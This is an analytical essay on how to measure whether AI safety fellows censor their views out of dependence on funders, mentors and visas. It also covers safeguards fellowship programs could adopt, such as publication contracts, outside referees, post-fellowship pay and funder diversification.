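The simplest way to find out whether fellows censor themselves is to ask them, but a fellow who is afraid to contradict her mentor may also be afraid to admit it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers to a sensitive question only if they have someone in mind, such as an employer, they think this person could learn their answer, at least roughly, they think they know which answer the person prefers, and they expect some harm if they give another. A researcher can't change a mentor's opinions or influence over a fellow's next job, but can make it much harder for the mentor to learn what the fellow said.

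### List experiments

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides fellows into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I moved to a new city for this fellowship" and "I had a full-time job before it". The other group sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "I have left a view about AI risk out of something I wrote because of how a funder, mentor or employer might react." Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 implies that about 20% of fellows have left out a view for this reason.

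A fellow who answers "three" reveals almost nothing about herself, but answering "five" reveals that all five statements are true of her, including the sensitive one. To make that answer unlikely, the harmless statements should include some that are rarely true of the same person.

The method needs a lot of people, because fellows' answers to the harmless statements vary much more than the small difference the researcher is looking for. Suppose the variance of the counts is 1 in the group with four statements and 1.2 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 20% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

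n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1.2) / 0.2² ≈ 430 people

MATS and Anthropic together take about 350 fellows a year if MATS runs two cohorts. If half of them answered, as in Kempner's survey of NIH researchers, collecting the 860 answers would take about five years. With only one year's 175 answers, the survey would reliably detect self-censorship only if at least 44% of fellows self-censored. The researcher could roughly halve the number of answers needed by giving every fellow two lists of different harmless statements and adding the sensitive statement to just one list.

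An ordinary anonymous question may therefore be more accurate than a list experiment, even if some people lie. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 1,000 people beats a direct question only if lying distorts the direct answers by more than 5.6 percentage points. By the same formula, the distortion would have to exceed about 13 points with 175 people. When Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments on the same subjects, the distortion was typically under 10 points. But it averaged 14 points where researchers expected people to overstate their support for an authoritarian government. We don't know which case fellows resemble more.

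List experiments have a mixed record when researchers can check the results. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, surveyed people who had voted in Mississippi in 2011, when the state rejected an anti-abortion amendment. A poll the day before had found that only 44% opposed the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. Voters in most of the 19 counties studied understated the "no" vote by more than 20 points when asked directly afterward. The list experiment came closer to the official count.

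A survey method can estimate a total more accurately and still be wrong about more individuals. Kuhn and Vivyan, in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had voted in 2017, then looked up each person in the official records. In both places, the list experiment's estimate of non-voting was closer to the true rate than the direct question's. In New Zealand, it was closer because the list experiment counted about 7.5% of actual voters as non-voters, compared with 0.2% for the direct question. It identified no more of the real non-voters. The London results were similar.

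Careless answers probably explain much of this. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If 14% of fellows did this, the estimated rate of self-censorship would be 7% even if nobody censored themselves. Fellows might answer carelessly despite being well educated and used to puzzles, since the people in Kuhn and Vivyan's samples were also relatively educated.

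The result also depends on what the sensitive statement is about. Suppose the statement is "I think the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 5%", and 30 of 100 fellows privately agree. If ten of them denied it to please alarmed mentors, and ten of the other 70 falsely claimed it to please skeptical ones, a direct question and a perfect list experiment would both give 30%, and the researcher would conclude that everyone had been honest. Hatz and Randahl (2024) simulated this kind of cancellation in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* and found that it pushes estimates of dishonesty toward zero. They suggest analyzing the groups separately, which would require even more fellows. A statement about having left out a view avoids most of the problem, since few people would falsely claim to have done that.

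### Randomized response

Randomized response hides each answer behind a die. Every fellow privately rolls one before answering the question "Have you left out a view about AI risk because of how a funder, mentor or employer might react?" She must say "yes" if she rolls a one and "no" if she rolls a six. On any other number, she tells the truth. The researcher never sees the die, so a "yes" may mean only that the fellow rolled a one. Overall,

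observed share of "yes" = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

If 30% of fellows say "yes", the estimated true share is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. With 400 people, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

| Method | Margin with 400 people | Margin with 175 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4 points | 6 points |
| Randomized response | 7 points | 10 points |
| Two lists per person | 15 points | 22 points |
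| One list per person | 21 points | 31 points |

These margins assume that the true share is 20% and that everyone follows the instructions. On these figures, randomized response is the better choice for a few hundred fellows, but it protects them less than they might think. If 20% of fellows have left out a view, 56% of those who answer "yes" have actually done so, and a mentor who saw a fellow's "yes" would have good reason to suspect her.

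Some people also refuse to say "yes" when the die roll requires it, because they don't want to incriminate themselves falsely, according to *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024). If a quarter of the fellows who rolled a one said "no" instead, the survey would give an estimate of 14% when the true share was 20%. In a variant called the crosswise method, the fellow considers the sensitive question and an unrelated one, such as "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?", and says only whether her two answers are the same. Neither response sounds like a confession, but people may be more likely to answer at random.

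In Mississippi, randomized response was more accurate than the list experiment, but other checks are less encouraging. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gathers studies that compared randomized response with records of what each person had done, such as drunk driving or cheating in an experiment. The estimates ranged from far too low to more than double the truth, and a few were negative, which can happen when people ignore the instructions. In one set of experiments it cites, at least 79% of participants said they understood the procedure, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them completely anonymous. An elaborate procedure with a die may itself persuade a fellow that the question is dangerous.

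Neither method can explain why fellows are silent, and both miss sincere adaptation and selection, as the faculty surveys do.

### Signed and anonymous estimates

A researcher could also compare what the same fellows say with and without their names attached. She might first ask each fellow for a confidential estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Two weeks later, she would ask a random half for an estimate to publish under their names and the others for a second confidential one. The second group is necessary because estimates can change without any pressure. A fellow might say 20% one week and 25% the next.

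This takes fewer people than a list experiment because it compares each fellow with herself. Suppose fellows' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but each fellow's own estimate typically changes by only 10 points between rounds. If signing shifts estimates by 5 points on average, about 63 fellows in each half would be enough to detect the shift. With only one estimate from each fellow, the researcher would need almost 400 in each half.

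Opposite shifts would cancel out in the average, so the researcher should also check whether estimates move more, in either direction, among fellows who sign, and whether they move toward the mentor's published view. This requires matching each signed estimate to the same fellow's confidential one, so the confidential estimates can't be fully anonymous. Leaving them unmatched is safer for fellows, but then the researcher can compare only the averages.

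A gap between signed and confidential estimates would be good evidence that fellows adjust what they say in public. It wouldn't show that funding was the reason, because a fellow may not want to look foolish in front of friends. If dependence is the cause, the gap should be larger among fellows with worse outside options. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence of honesty, since a fellow who distrusts the researcher may give the public answer both times, and one who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

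Fellows would find it easier to answer questions about other people than about themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues describe surveys in which some respondents estimate how many people "would say" they agree with a policy, and others estimate how many "would truly agree". If fellows thought that 80% of their cohort would say AI takeover is likely but only 50% believed it, they would be describing a cohort under pressure to say so. They might be wrong about one another, though, and perceive self-censorship that isn't happening.

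### Before, during and after a fellowship

Fellows' published statements are easier to collect than survey answers. A researcher could compare what fellows wrote during a fellowship with what they wrote two years later. Any change could be a sign of self-censorship, but new beliefs or a new employer could also explain it.

If a researcher stops calling for a halt to AI development after moving from MATS to an AI company, readers can't tell from her published work whether she has begun to censor herself or is speaking freely for the first time.

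Confidential estimates from before, during and after the fellowship would help to separate silence, sincere adaptation and selection. Suppose the fellows in a program publicly put the risk at 25% on average, while similar people outside it say 15%. Simple versions of the three explanations predict different numbers:

| Explanation | Confidential, before | Confidential, during | Signed, during | Signed, after finding independent work |
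|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or pretense | 15% | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Sincere adaptation | 15% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Selection | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The researcher should collect the "before" estimates after the program has made its offers, so that applicants don't think their answers will affect their chances. To confirm a selection effect, she would also need estimates from rejected applicants and from people who considered applying but didn't. MATS turns down most of its applicants, so there would be many rejected applicants to ask.

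People who narrowly missed a place make a useful comparison group because they probably resemble the fellows who narrowly got in, and they read the same news about AI over the same months. If the fellows' confidential estimates rise by 10 points and the comparison group's rise by 8, the program probably accounts for only about 2 of the 10. Some people in the comparison group will join another program with the same funder, which would make the program's effect look smaller than it is.

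Even with this design, the researcher can't tell good arguments from social pressure, since both change what a fellow privately believes. The researcher could ask fellows to write the best objections to their own view. A fellow persuaded by arguments should usually know these objections, while one who gradually adopted her cohort's view may not have heard them. The results would be suggestive at best, because some people are better at explaining the other side.

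### What happened to writing on digital minds?

Fellows' public writing can be studied without relying on their willingness to answer a survey. Good Ventures withdrew from research on digital minds in June 2024 and returned in October 2025, which allows a before-and-after comparison of that writing, much like the one Rohner and colleagues made with economists.

The researcher would start with everyone who had written about AI safety or digital minds in the two years before June 2024. She would estimate how much of each person's income came from Good Ventures, directly or through an employer, using grant lists from before the withdrawal. Then she would collect their papers and forum posts from mid-2022 onward and have someone who didn't know the authors or dates mark which ones discussed digital minds. The effect of the withdrawal is

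(reliant after − reliant before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of pieces on digital minds fell from 10% to 6% among people who relied heavily on Good Ventures, and rose from 8% to 9% among the others. The estimated effect would be −4 − 1 = −5 percentage points. If the effect shrank after October 2025, the evidence for self-censorship would be much stronger, because an unrelated trend could explain both changes only if it changed direction twice at the right times.

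Writing about digital minds could drop simply because nobody was paying for it anymore. The most informative cases are therefore authors whom Good Ventures funded for other work, such as interpretability, and who wrote about digital minds in their spare time. They lost no money for that writing, so if they stopped too, they were probably worried about how it would look or saw no future in the subject.

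There are several other threats to the comparison:

- Few people write about digital minds. With 100 pieces from each group in each period, and a tenth of them on the subject, the margin of error would be about 12 points, which would swamp an effect of 5.
- Money from Good Ventures reaches many people through intermediaries, so some of the "others" may have been just as worried. This would hide part of the effect.
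- Papers take months to finish. Work begun before June 2024 would have kept appearing after it, so forum posts may give a clearer date.
- Another donor or an AI company may have become interested in digital minds around the same time, and may have hired mostly from one of the two groups.
- Someone who changed subject in 2024 may not have changed back in 2025, so a missing recovery doesn't prove that the drop had another cause.

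Before trusting any result, the researcher should check that the two groups' output followed similar trends before June 2024. She should also keep counting people who left the field, since they may be the most affected.

The pattern could help identify the cause. If reliant authors dropped digital minds within weeks but told an outside interviewer they still cared about the subject, that would suggest self-censorship. If they still thought it unimportant after October 2025, even in confidence, their views may have sincerely changed. If each author wrote as much about it as before, but fewer people interested in it joined organizations that relied on Good Ventures, the explanation would be selection. Even a clear result would leave open whether fellows shade their estimates of AI risk, because avoiding a subject is different from misstating a risk.

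### Do existing surveys ask who pays?

Adding a question about funding sources to large surveys of AI researchers could be a cheap way to answer some of these questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses to the largest such survey, collected in mid-2024. The paper reports respondents' sector, country, gender and highest degree, but mentions no question about who funds them. Nor does it mention one in its descriptions of four other surveys, including a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers estimated the risk of human extinction.

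O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than those in other sectors to say that the public worries too much about AI. But they counted professors as university researchers whether their labs ran on a company's grant or only on public money. Two more questions would separate these groups: who pays the largest share of your income or research costs, and, more important for measuring dependence, how long would it take you to replace that money?

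Researchers still couldn't learn much about fellows from these surveys, because fellows would make up a tiny part of the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues got responses from only 7.6% of the people they invited, so those with the most to lose may be missing.

### Who should hold the answers?

Removing names does little to protect people in a group as small as a cohort. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that zip code, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. In a cohort of 16, like GovAI's in Washington, a nationality and a research topic would probably identify most people. Even a total can expose people, because if all 16 said they had left out a view, everyone would know each person's answer.

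To find out whether fellows censor themselves because of their visas, researchers have to ask about immigration status, which is one of the details most likely to identify a fellow and one of the most harmful to leak. It would be safer to ask only whether a fellow's right to stay depends on the program, to combine several cohorts, and to publish no figure for a group of fewer than about ten. Researchers should also wait until the fellows' extensions have been decided before publishing anything.

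Neither the funder nor the program should hold the individual answers, even if both are trustworthy. Otherwise a fellow has good reason to think that someone with power over her extension, visa or next job could read them, and the survey will then measure how much she trusts those organizations. Staff also move between organizations in this field, so she can't know who will have access to the program's files in three years. The funder and the program would also both look good if the survey found no problem.

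A university group with its own ethics review would be a better choice to run the study, provided it doesn't depend on the same funder. It could store names separately from answers and destroy the list linking them after the last round. The funder could still pay for the study if it agreed in advance to see only the published totals and not to block them. The invitation should explain these arrangements briefly, because a long assurance of secrecy can make people wonder what there is to fear.

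## What safeguards could fellowship programs use?

A program can protect its fellows without first finding out how many censor themselves, since some protections cost almost nothing. By the earlier rule, a fellow speaks if doing so is worth more to her than p × L, where p is how likely she thinks punishment is and L is what she would lose. Extra pay, a secure visa and a second funder reduce L. Contracts and outside assessors mostly reduce p. Nobody seems to have tested any of these on fellows, so the case for each rests on evidence from other fields or on reasoning about incentives.

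### Why isn't a promise enough?

The easiest safeguard is to tell people that their opinions won't count against them, as Karnofsky did on behalf of Open Philanthropy. But a promise leaves L unchanged, and it reduces p only as far as fellows believe it. In the earlier example, the fellow on a visa who found a flaw in her mentor's paper thinks there is a 5% chance that he would withhold his endorsement, and she would speak only if the chance were below 2.5%. If the program's director promises to protect critics, and she thinks this has a 40% chance of restraining her mentor, her estimate falls to 3%, which is still too high for her to speak.

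A fellow may reasonably doubt a director's promise not to punish criticism. A director who meant to punish critics would make the same promise, and the fellow's mentor may work for another organization and never have agreed to it. She would have more reason to believe the promise if the program had put it in a contract or paid her in advance. The program could also name past fellows, with their permission, who criticized their mentors and still got extensions. Fellows judge the risk partly by watching one another, so a few names may reassure them more than a policy does.

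### What OpenAI's leavers signed

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed (Vox, quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was probably worth millions of dollars.

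Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he had not known about the provision. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, documents leaked to Vox suggested that he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that contained the threat. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reports that the company's strategy chief told staff the provision dated from 2019.

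OpenAI's power over former employees' equity could have silenced people even if the company never intended to use it. A former employee who had $2 million in equity and saw a 1% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $20,000 for publishing one critical blog post.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It kept the ban for those it had also promised not to criticize. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that over 500 people may have signed the agreements. When the list appeared, only five had publicly reported being released. Some of the former staff on the list had moved to jobs evaluating AI systems or advising governments. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders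 couldn't tell which of these people were free to criticize OpenAI.

Anthropic had used milder terms. One of its co-founders wrote that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to equity. Anthropic began removing the clauses that June and told people who had signed them that they could say so.

Fellows usually have no equity to lose, and no fellowship has been reported to have a clause like OpenAI's. A program can still rule one out with a few hours of a lawyer's time. The contract should let fellows criticize the program, its funders, their mentor and the mentor's employer, and show the contract to anyone. The same permissions should apply to anything else fellows sign when they join. According to Neowin, one former OpenAI employee said the documents he signed when he joined still limited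 what he could say.

Such a clause protects a fellow from a lawsuit or the loss of her stipend. It can't guarantee her a warm reference from a mentor, and few fellows could afford to sue a program that violated the clause.

### What do the company fellowships promise?

OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for independent research by people outside the company. The announcement covers dates, mentors, pay and the work OpenAI expects, but doesn't mention whether the company may review a paper before publication or whether fellows may criticize it.

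Anthropic leaves out the same two things in its call for the 2026 cohorts. But it expects fellows to produce something public, and over 80% of those in earlier cohorts wrote papers, so it doesn't keep most of their work secret. Anthropic said in its first announcement that fellows would not officially be its employees, so the rules on what employees may publish might not apply to them, but a fellow would have to read her contract to be sure.

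An applicant should be able to read a fellowship's terms before she accepts. Stanford Law School (2024) posts the agreement that the school, the fellow and her host organization sign for a one-year fellowship in public interest law. The agreement uses the fellow's original application as the general description of her work, so she has a written record of what she agreed to do. A company could also publish its fellowship contract without revealing anything about its models.

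Companies have legitimate reasons to read a paper before it is published. It might describe a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed, or give too much detail about making a pathogen. But OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mostly with open models and public interfaces, so they should have few company secrets to reveal.

A reasonable contract might give the company 14 days to object to publication, with written reasons and on grounds listed in advance. If the company didn't reply, the fellow could publish. Fourteen days is a sixth of a 12-week program, so she would need to submit a draft early or publish after she leaves. If the contract let the company block dangerous information, the company could abuse that exception by calling an embarrassing result dangerous, so someone outside the company should settle disputes.

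Nonprofit programs need a similar rule, because many of their mentors work at AI companies. A mentor's employer may have to review a paper before he can put his name on it, and a former OpenAI employee said such reviews were largely about appearances. The contract could let the fellow publish without the mentor's name if permission doesn't come in time, though she would lose a well-known coauthor.

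These safeguards don't remove the incentive created by the prospect of a job. Anthropic lists interest in working there full-time among the signs that an applicant may be a good fit, and over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received an offer. A fellow whose contract allows criticism of Anthropic may still hold back in the hope of being hired.

### Can donors stay out of the work?

Journalists have more experience of keeping donors from influencing the work they fund. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early- and mid-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and NBC News. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving. According to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, most fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000 for a 12-month program, including nine months in a newsroom.

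Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors choose or edit the fellows' stories. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) cites people familiar with the arrangements at three host companies, who said that the newsroom's own editors direct the fellows. Tarbell's publication Transformer has written rules, *Editorial standards and ethics*, that bar funders from choosing or reviewing stories and require disclosure when a story is about one of them. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts a similar Institute for Nonprofit News standard, under which donors have no right to review the work.

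In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a note disclosing the connection. Nobody has shown that a donor influenced the story, but its first readers didn't know about the funding.

The separation also doesn't affect who becomes a fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects of the 2025 fellows' stories. The newspaper did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may write about these subjects just as often. Tarbell says it doesn't select for ideology, but its ideal applicant for the placements that began in September 2025 was concerned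 about the potential risks of advanced AI, so reporters who weren't worried had some reason not to apply.

Tarbell's arrangement would be harder to copy in a research fellowship, because an NBC editor's salary doesn't come from Tarbell's donors, while a MATS fellow's mentor may work at a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving also supports. A program could come closer to Tarbell's arrangement by placing some fellows in university departments that have their own income. Even then, hosts may not want to offend a program that gives them free staff. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs.

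### Who should judge a fellow's work?

MATS uses blind review for extension applications and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. But an applicant also needs her mentor's endorsement, which lets one person block an extension. The program could accept a second referee's endorsement instead, and keep the blind review to maintain standards.

Suppose the fellow on a visa thinks there is a 5% chance that her mentor would refuse to endorse her out of spite, and an independent 5% chance that the second referee would. The chance of losing both endorsements is 0.25%, far below the 2.5% below which she would speak. If the second referee would instead follow the mentor in refusing half the time, the chance is 2.5%, and she would be indifferent between speaking and staying silent. The second referee therefore has to be someone who doesn't need the mentor's goodwill.

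Research managers at MATS are well placed to read fellows' work because they already meet most fellows every week. But they work for a program that needs to keep its mentors, and a fellow may not confide in someone who will later assess her. An outside researcher could read her work instead. At an assumed $100 an hour and three hours per fellow, this would cost $36,000 for a cohort of 120. Fellows might try to guess what the outside reader believes, so the program shouldn't name the reader until after the decision.

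AI companies could separate these roles more fully. Anthropic funds Claude Corps, a year-long program that places fellows in nonprofits, but one nonprofit employs the fellows and another leads the evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps*. These fellows don't do safety research, but a company could run a research fellowship the same way. The safeguard would be weaker if the employer relied on the company for most of its income, because the employer might then act on what it thought the company wanted.

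A fellow who thinks someone has punished her also needs somewhere to complain. MATS has two feedback forms, one that only its two executive directors can see and one that only its board can see. It asks people to use the second only for matters that need the board's attention. An ombudsman, an independent person who hears complaints in confidence, might get more use. Hiring one for two days a month, at an assumed $1,000 a day, would cost $24,000 a year, which several programs could share.

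The ombudsman would need the power to order a new review of an extension decision. Otherwise, a fellow would take a risk by complaining and gain little. A suitable ombudsman may be hard to find. When Tani asked a prominent media ethics expert about Tarbell, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved. A retired academic from another field might be a better choice, but would need time to learn how the AI safety field works.

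### Disclosure and assigned criticism

Every fellow's paper could state who paid for the work and where the mentor is employed. This costs nothing and helps readers decide how far to trust the conclusions. But it doesn't make the fellow any freer to speak, and the study of social media research found that authors often leave such information out.

A program can also pay for criticism. Open Philanthropy did this with its worldview contest, but entrants had to be willing to be associated with their objections. A program could instead choose a few fellows at random and ask each to write the best case against their mentor's research agenda. Since the fellows didn't choose the task, their mentors couldn't infer much about their opinions from what they wrote, which removes most of the risk to their reputations in Morris's model.

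If six fellows each spent two weeks on this at MATS's rate, it would cost $19,200 in stipends, the same as one fellow's pay for the whole program. Some fellows would probably treat it as a school exercise and raise only safe objections. To discourage that, the program could have outside readers judge the essays and publish the best ones, anonymously if the writers prefer.

### Longer awards

The best evidence that secure funding changes what researchers do comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit that supports biologists for about five years at a time. HHMI lets them change projects freely and is lenient at the first review. If it doesn't renew an investigator's funding, it supports her for two more years while she looks for other money. NIH grants typically last three to five years, cover a specific project and end if the agency doesn't renew them.

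The two systems reward different choices. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all the money on it anyway, knowing that he would lose his grant if it failed. The project worked and later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Other scientists might well have taken the advice.

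Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed other grants, mostly from the NIH. They left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, then weighted the rest so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. They estimate that joining HHMI increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. We would expect increases in both very successful and unsuccessful papers if security had led the investigators to take risks.

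The study doesn't measure whether anyone became more willing to disagree with a funder. Its closest evidence is that reviewers gave HHMI investigators' NIH grant proposals worse scores than the comparison group's. The investigators may have proposed ideas the reviewers disliked, or they may have put less effort into applications they didn't need.

These results may not apply to fellows. HHMI investigators had already produced important work, and most were close to getting tenure. Azoulay and colleagues warn that less exceptional scientists might not respond in the same way. The investigators also had university posts to fall back on and detailed feedback from leading scientists. They had more money than NIH grantees but published no more papers per dollar. Their output exceeded the grantees' only after four or five years, much longer than any AI safety fellowship. A novice with that much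 freedom might spend a year on a bad idea.

MATS could give everyone a longer award by making its extension automatic. In a cohort of 120, about 30 fellows don't get an extension. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists the monthly cost of an extension as $7,680 for the fellow and $8,000 for compute, so six more months for those 30 would cost $2.8 million. MATS would also be less able to stop supporting people whose research isn't working. Each fellow would still need a reference after nine months, so the pressure might only be delayed.

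### Notice and pay after the fellowship

It would be much cheaper to pay fellows for a while after they leave. At MATS's current rate of $1,600 a week, 12 more weeks for the same 30 people would cost

30 × 12 × $1,600 = $576,000

This is 25% of the whole cohort's stipends. It doesn't include housing, which MATS provides during the program. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow, the same money would pay for 14 more places. The program would have to decide whether protecting fellows is worth admitting fewer of them.

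The cost falls if payments stop once a fellow starts another job. If fellows took 12 weeks on average to find one, with offers arriving at a steady rate, the total would be about $364,000. MATS has recently found a similar amount to raise fellows' pay. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, and fellows in the winter 2027 program will get $19,200. For a cohort of 120, the increase comes to about $504,000.

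Pay after the fellowship protects some people much better than others. In the earlier example, the citizen already felt safe enough to speak. Twelve weeks' pay would replace about a third of the $60,000 the visa holder stood to lose, and at a 5% risk she would still keep quiet. The pay also has to be automatic, because if the program could withhold it from someone who had been "difficult", fellows would risk losing it too by speaking up.

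Deciding on extensions earlier would help both the fellows who get them and those who don't, with almost no downside. An extension typically begins about two weeks after the main program ends, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*, so a fellow turned down on the last day would have very little time to find something else. If MATS decided by week eight, she would have six weeks instead of two. A fellow who was offered an extension could also speak freely for the last month, provided her mentor couldn't withdraw the offer. Reviewers would see less finished work, but they could judge the research plan that fellows already submit halfway through.

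Programs can also improve fellows' outside options by introducing them to employers. Constellation says 80% of Astra's first cohort found full-time jobs in AI safety, though some would have found them anyway. Introductions to universities, government and ordinary software companies would be especially useful, because those employers don't depend on the same funder.

### What can a program do about visas?

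A program that needs J-1 visas could ask a university or exchange organization to sponsor them, so that neither the funder nor the program controls a fellow's immigration record. The outside sponsor would still have to end her stay if the program told it that she no longer had a place. Her contract should therefore guarantee the full original term, with a new mentor if hers withdraws. This would cost a 12-week program little, since it has already budgeted for her stipend.

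Some fellows could get a visa that doesn't depend on the program, such as Britain's Global Talent visa. The program could pay the fees and find senior researchers other than the mentor to recommend them. But someone with only a few months of research experience may not qualify, so this option is more useful toward the end of an extension than at the start of a fellowship.

Independent legal advice would reach more people. Anthropic retains an immigration lawyer to help with visas for full-time staff, but a fellow needs a lawyer who works for her and won't report her questions to the program. About half of MATS fellows are international, so giving each of them two hours of advice at an assumed $400 an hour would cost $48,000 for a cohort of 120. Advice can correct the mistaken belief that someone who loses a post must leave the country at once.

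These measures address only the risk from a sponsor. If a fellow fears the government, a lawyer can explain the danger but can't remove it. Also, the evidence that secure visas help people is about job changes, not speech.

### Would more funders help?

A program could refuse to take more than half its money from any one source. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want this limit, which can work like a matching grant because each dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

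Suddenly limiting how much a program can take from one funder could force large cuts. Suppose a program spends $10 million a year and gets 72% of it from one funder, the same as that funder's share of the field in 2025. The other donors give $2.8 million. If the main funder could give no more than the other donors combined, the program's budget would fall to $5.6 million, and it would lose about 108 places at $40,800 each. To stay the same size, it would need another $2.2 million from other donors, so lowering the limit over several years would be better.

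The limit should count money by its original source, so Moskovitz's money counts as coming from one funder even if it arrives through two intermediaries. A matching donor also gains influence, because the program loses two dollars for every dollar that donor withdraws. Fellows might then have to worry about offending both donors.

Having more than one funder has helped in at least one case. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, admits that it was slow to recognize the growing value of technical safety work, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. Researchers in that area had another source of funding in the meantime. It is unknown whether they also spoke more freely, though the drug trials with a second kind of funder are somewhat encouraging.

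Lewars, who reported that grantees worry about what Coefficient Giving will think, would rather have two funders of its size than one twice as large. He argues that a grantee's survival can depend on a single program officer's decision, which may be wrong. A scandal at the main funder would also hurt everyone who relied on it, as happened when the smaller FTX Foundation collapsed. Few organizations are good at judging both a $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established one.

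He also argues that a sudden influx of money from AI fortunes would sit unspent if it all went to existing grantmakers, because he doubts that a large one can more than double its giving in a year.

He also takes the objections seriously. New foundations might hire staff away from the old ones, or recruit from the same small pool of people and end up with the same opinions. Their early grants would probably be worse because they'd have less experience. Funders would spend time coordinating and sometimes accidentally pay twice for the same work.

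The most serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one funder to approve it. If five funders decide independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Lewars replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, that they could discuss their assessments with each other, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

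But if funders discussed applicants with one another, they would also weaken the protection for dissenters. Suppose a fellow has a good proposal that challenges the field's usual assumptions, and each funder has a 20% chance of accepting it. If she applies to five funders that decide independently, her chance of getting money is 67%. If they discuss every applicant and decide together, it could fall to 20%. Funders could avoid much of this by warning one another about specific dangers, such as a project that would publish instructions for a weapon, and keeping their opinions of applicants to themselves.

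### Where should a program start?

The right order depends mostly on money and on who the funder is. A small program, such as one with 16 fellows, can't afford much extra pay, and its fellows are easy to identify if they complain. It could begin with changes that need no large budget:

1. Publish a contract that lets fellows publish and criticize anyone involved.
2. Decide on further support at least a month before the fellowship ends.
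3. Find an outside referee for each fellow.
4. Share an ombudsman and an immigration lawyer with other programs.

A program with more than a hundred fellows should be able to do all of this and also reduce what they stand to lose:

1. Adopt the same contract, and get mentors' employers to accept it.
2. Let a second referee's endorsement replace the mentor's.
3. Guarantee visa holders their full term and give them independent legal advice.
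4. Pay fellows who have no extension or job for up to 12 weeks.
5. Bring the largest funder's share down to half over several years.

An AI company is usually its program's only funder, and it may also be the subject of the research and the fellow's hoped-for employer. It has the money for generous pay, so the harder part is giving up control:

1. Publish a contract that permits criticism of the company and limits reviews to 14 days and a few listed grounds.
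2. Have an outside organization with other sources of income employ the fellows and settle disputes over publication.
3. Introduce fellows to other employers, and pay those who don't get a job offer for 12 weeks. At Anthropic's rate, this would cost $46,200 each.
4. Require papers about the company's own models to disclose who paid for them.
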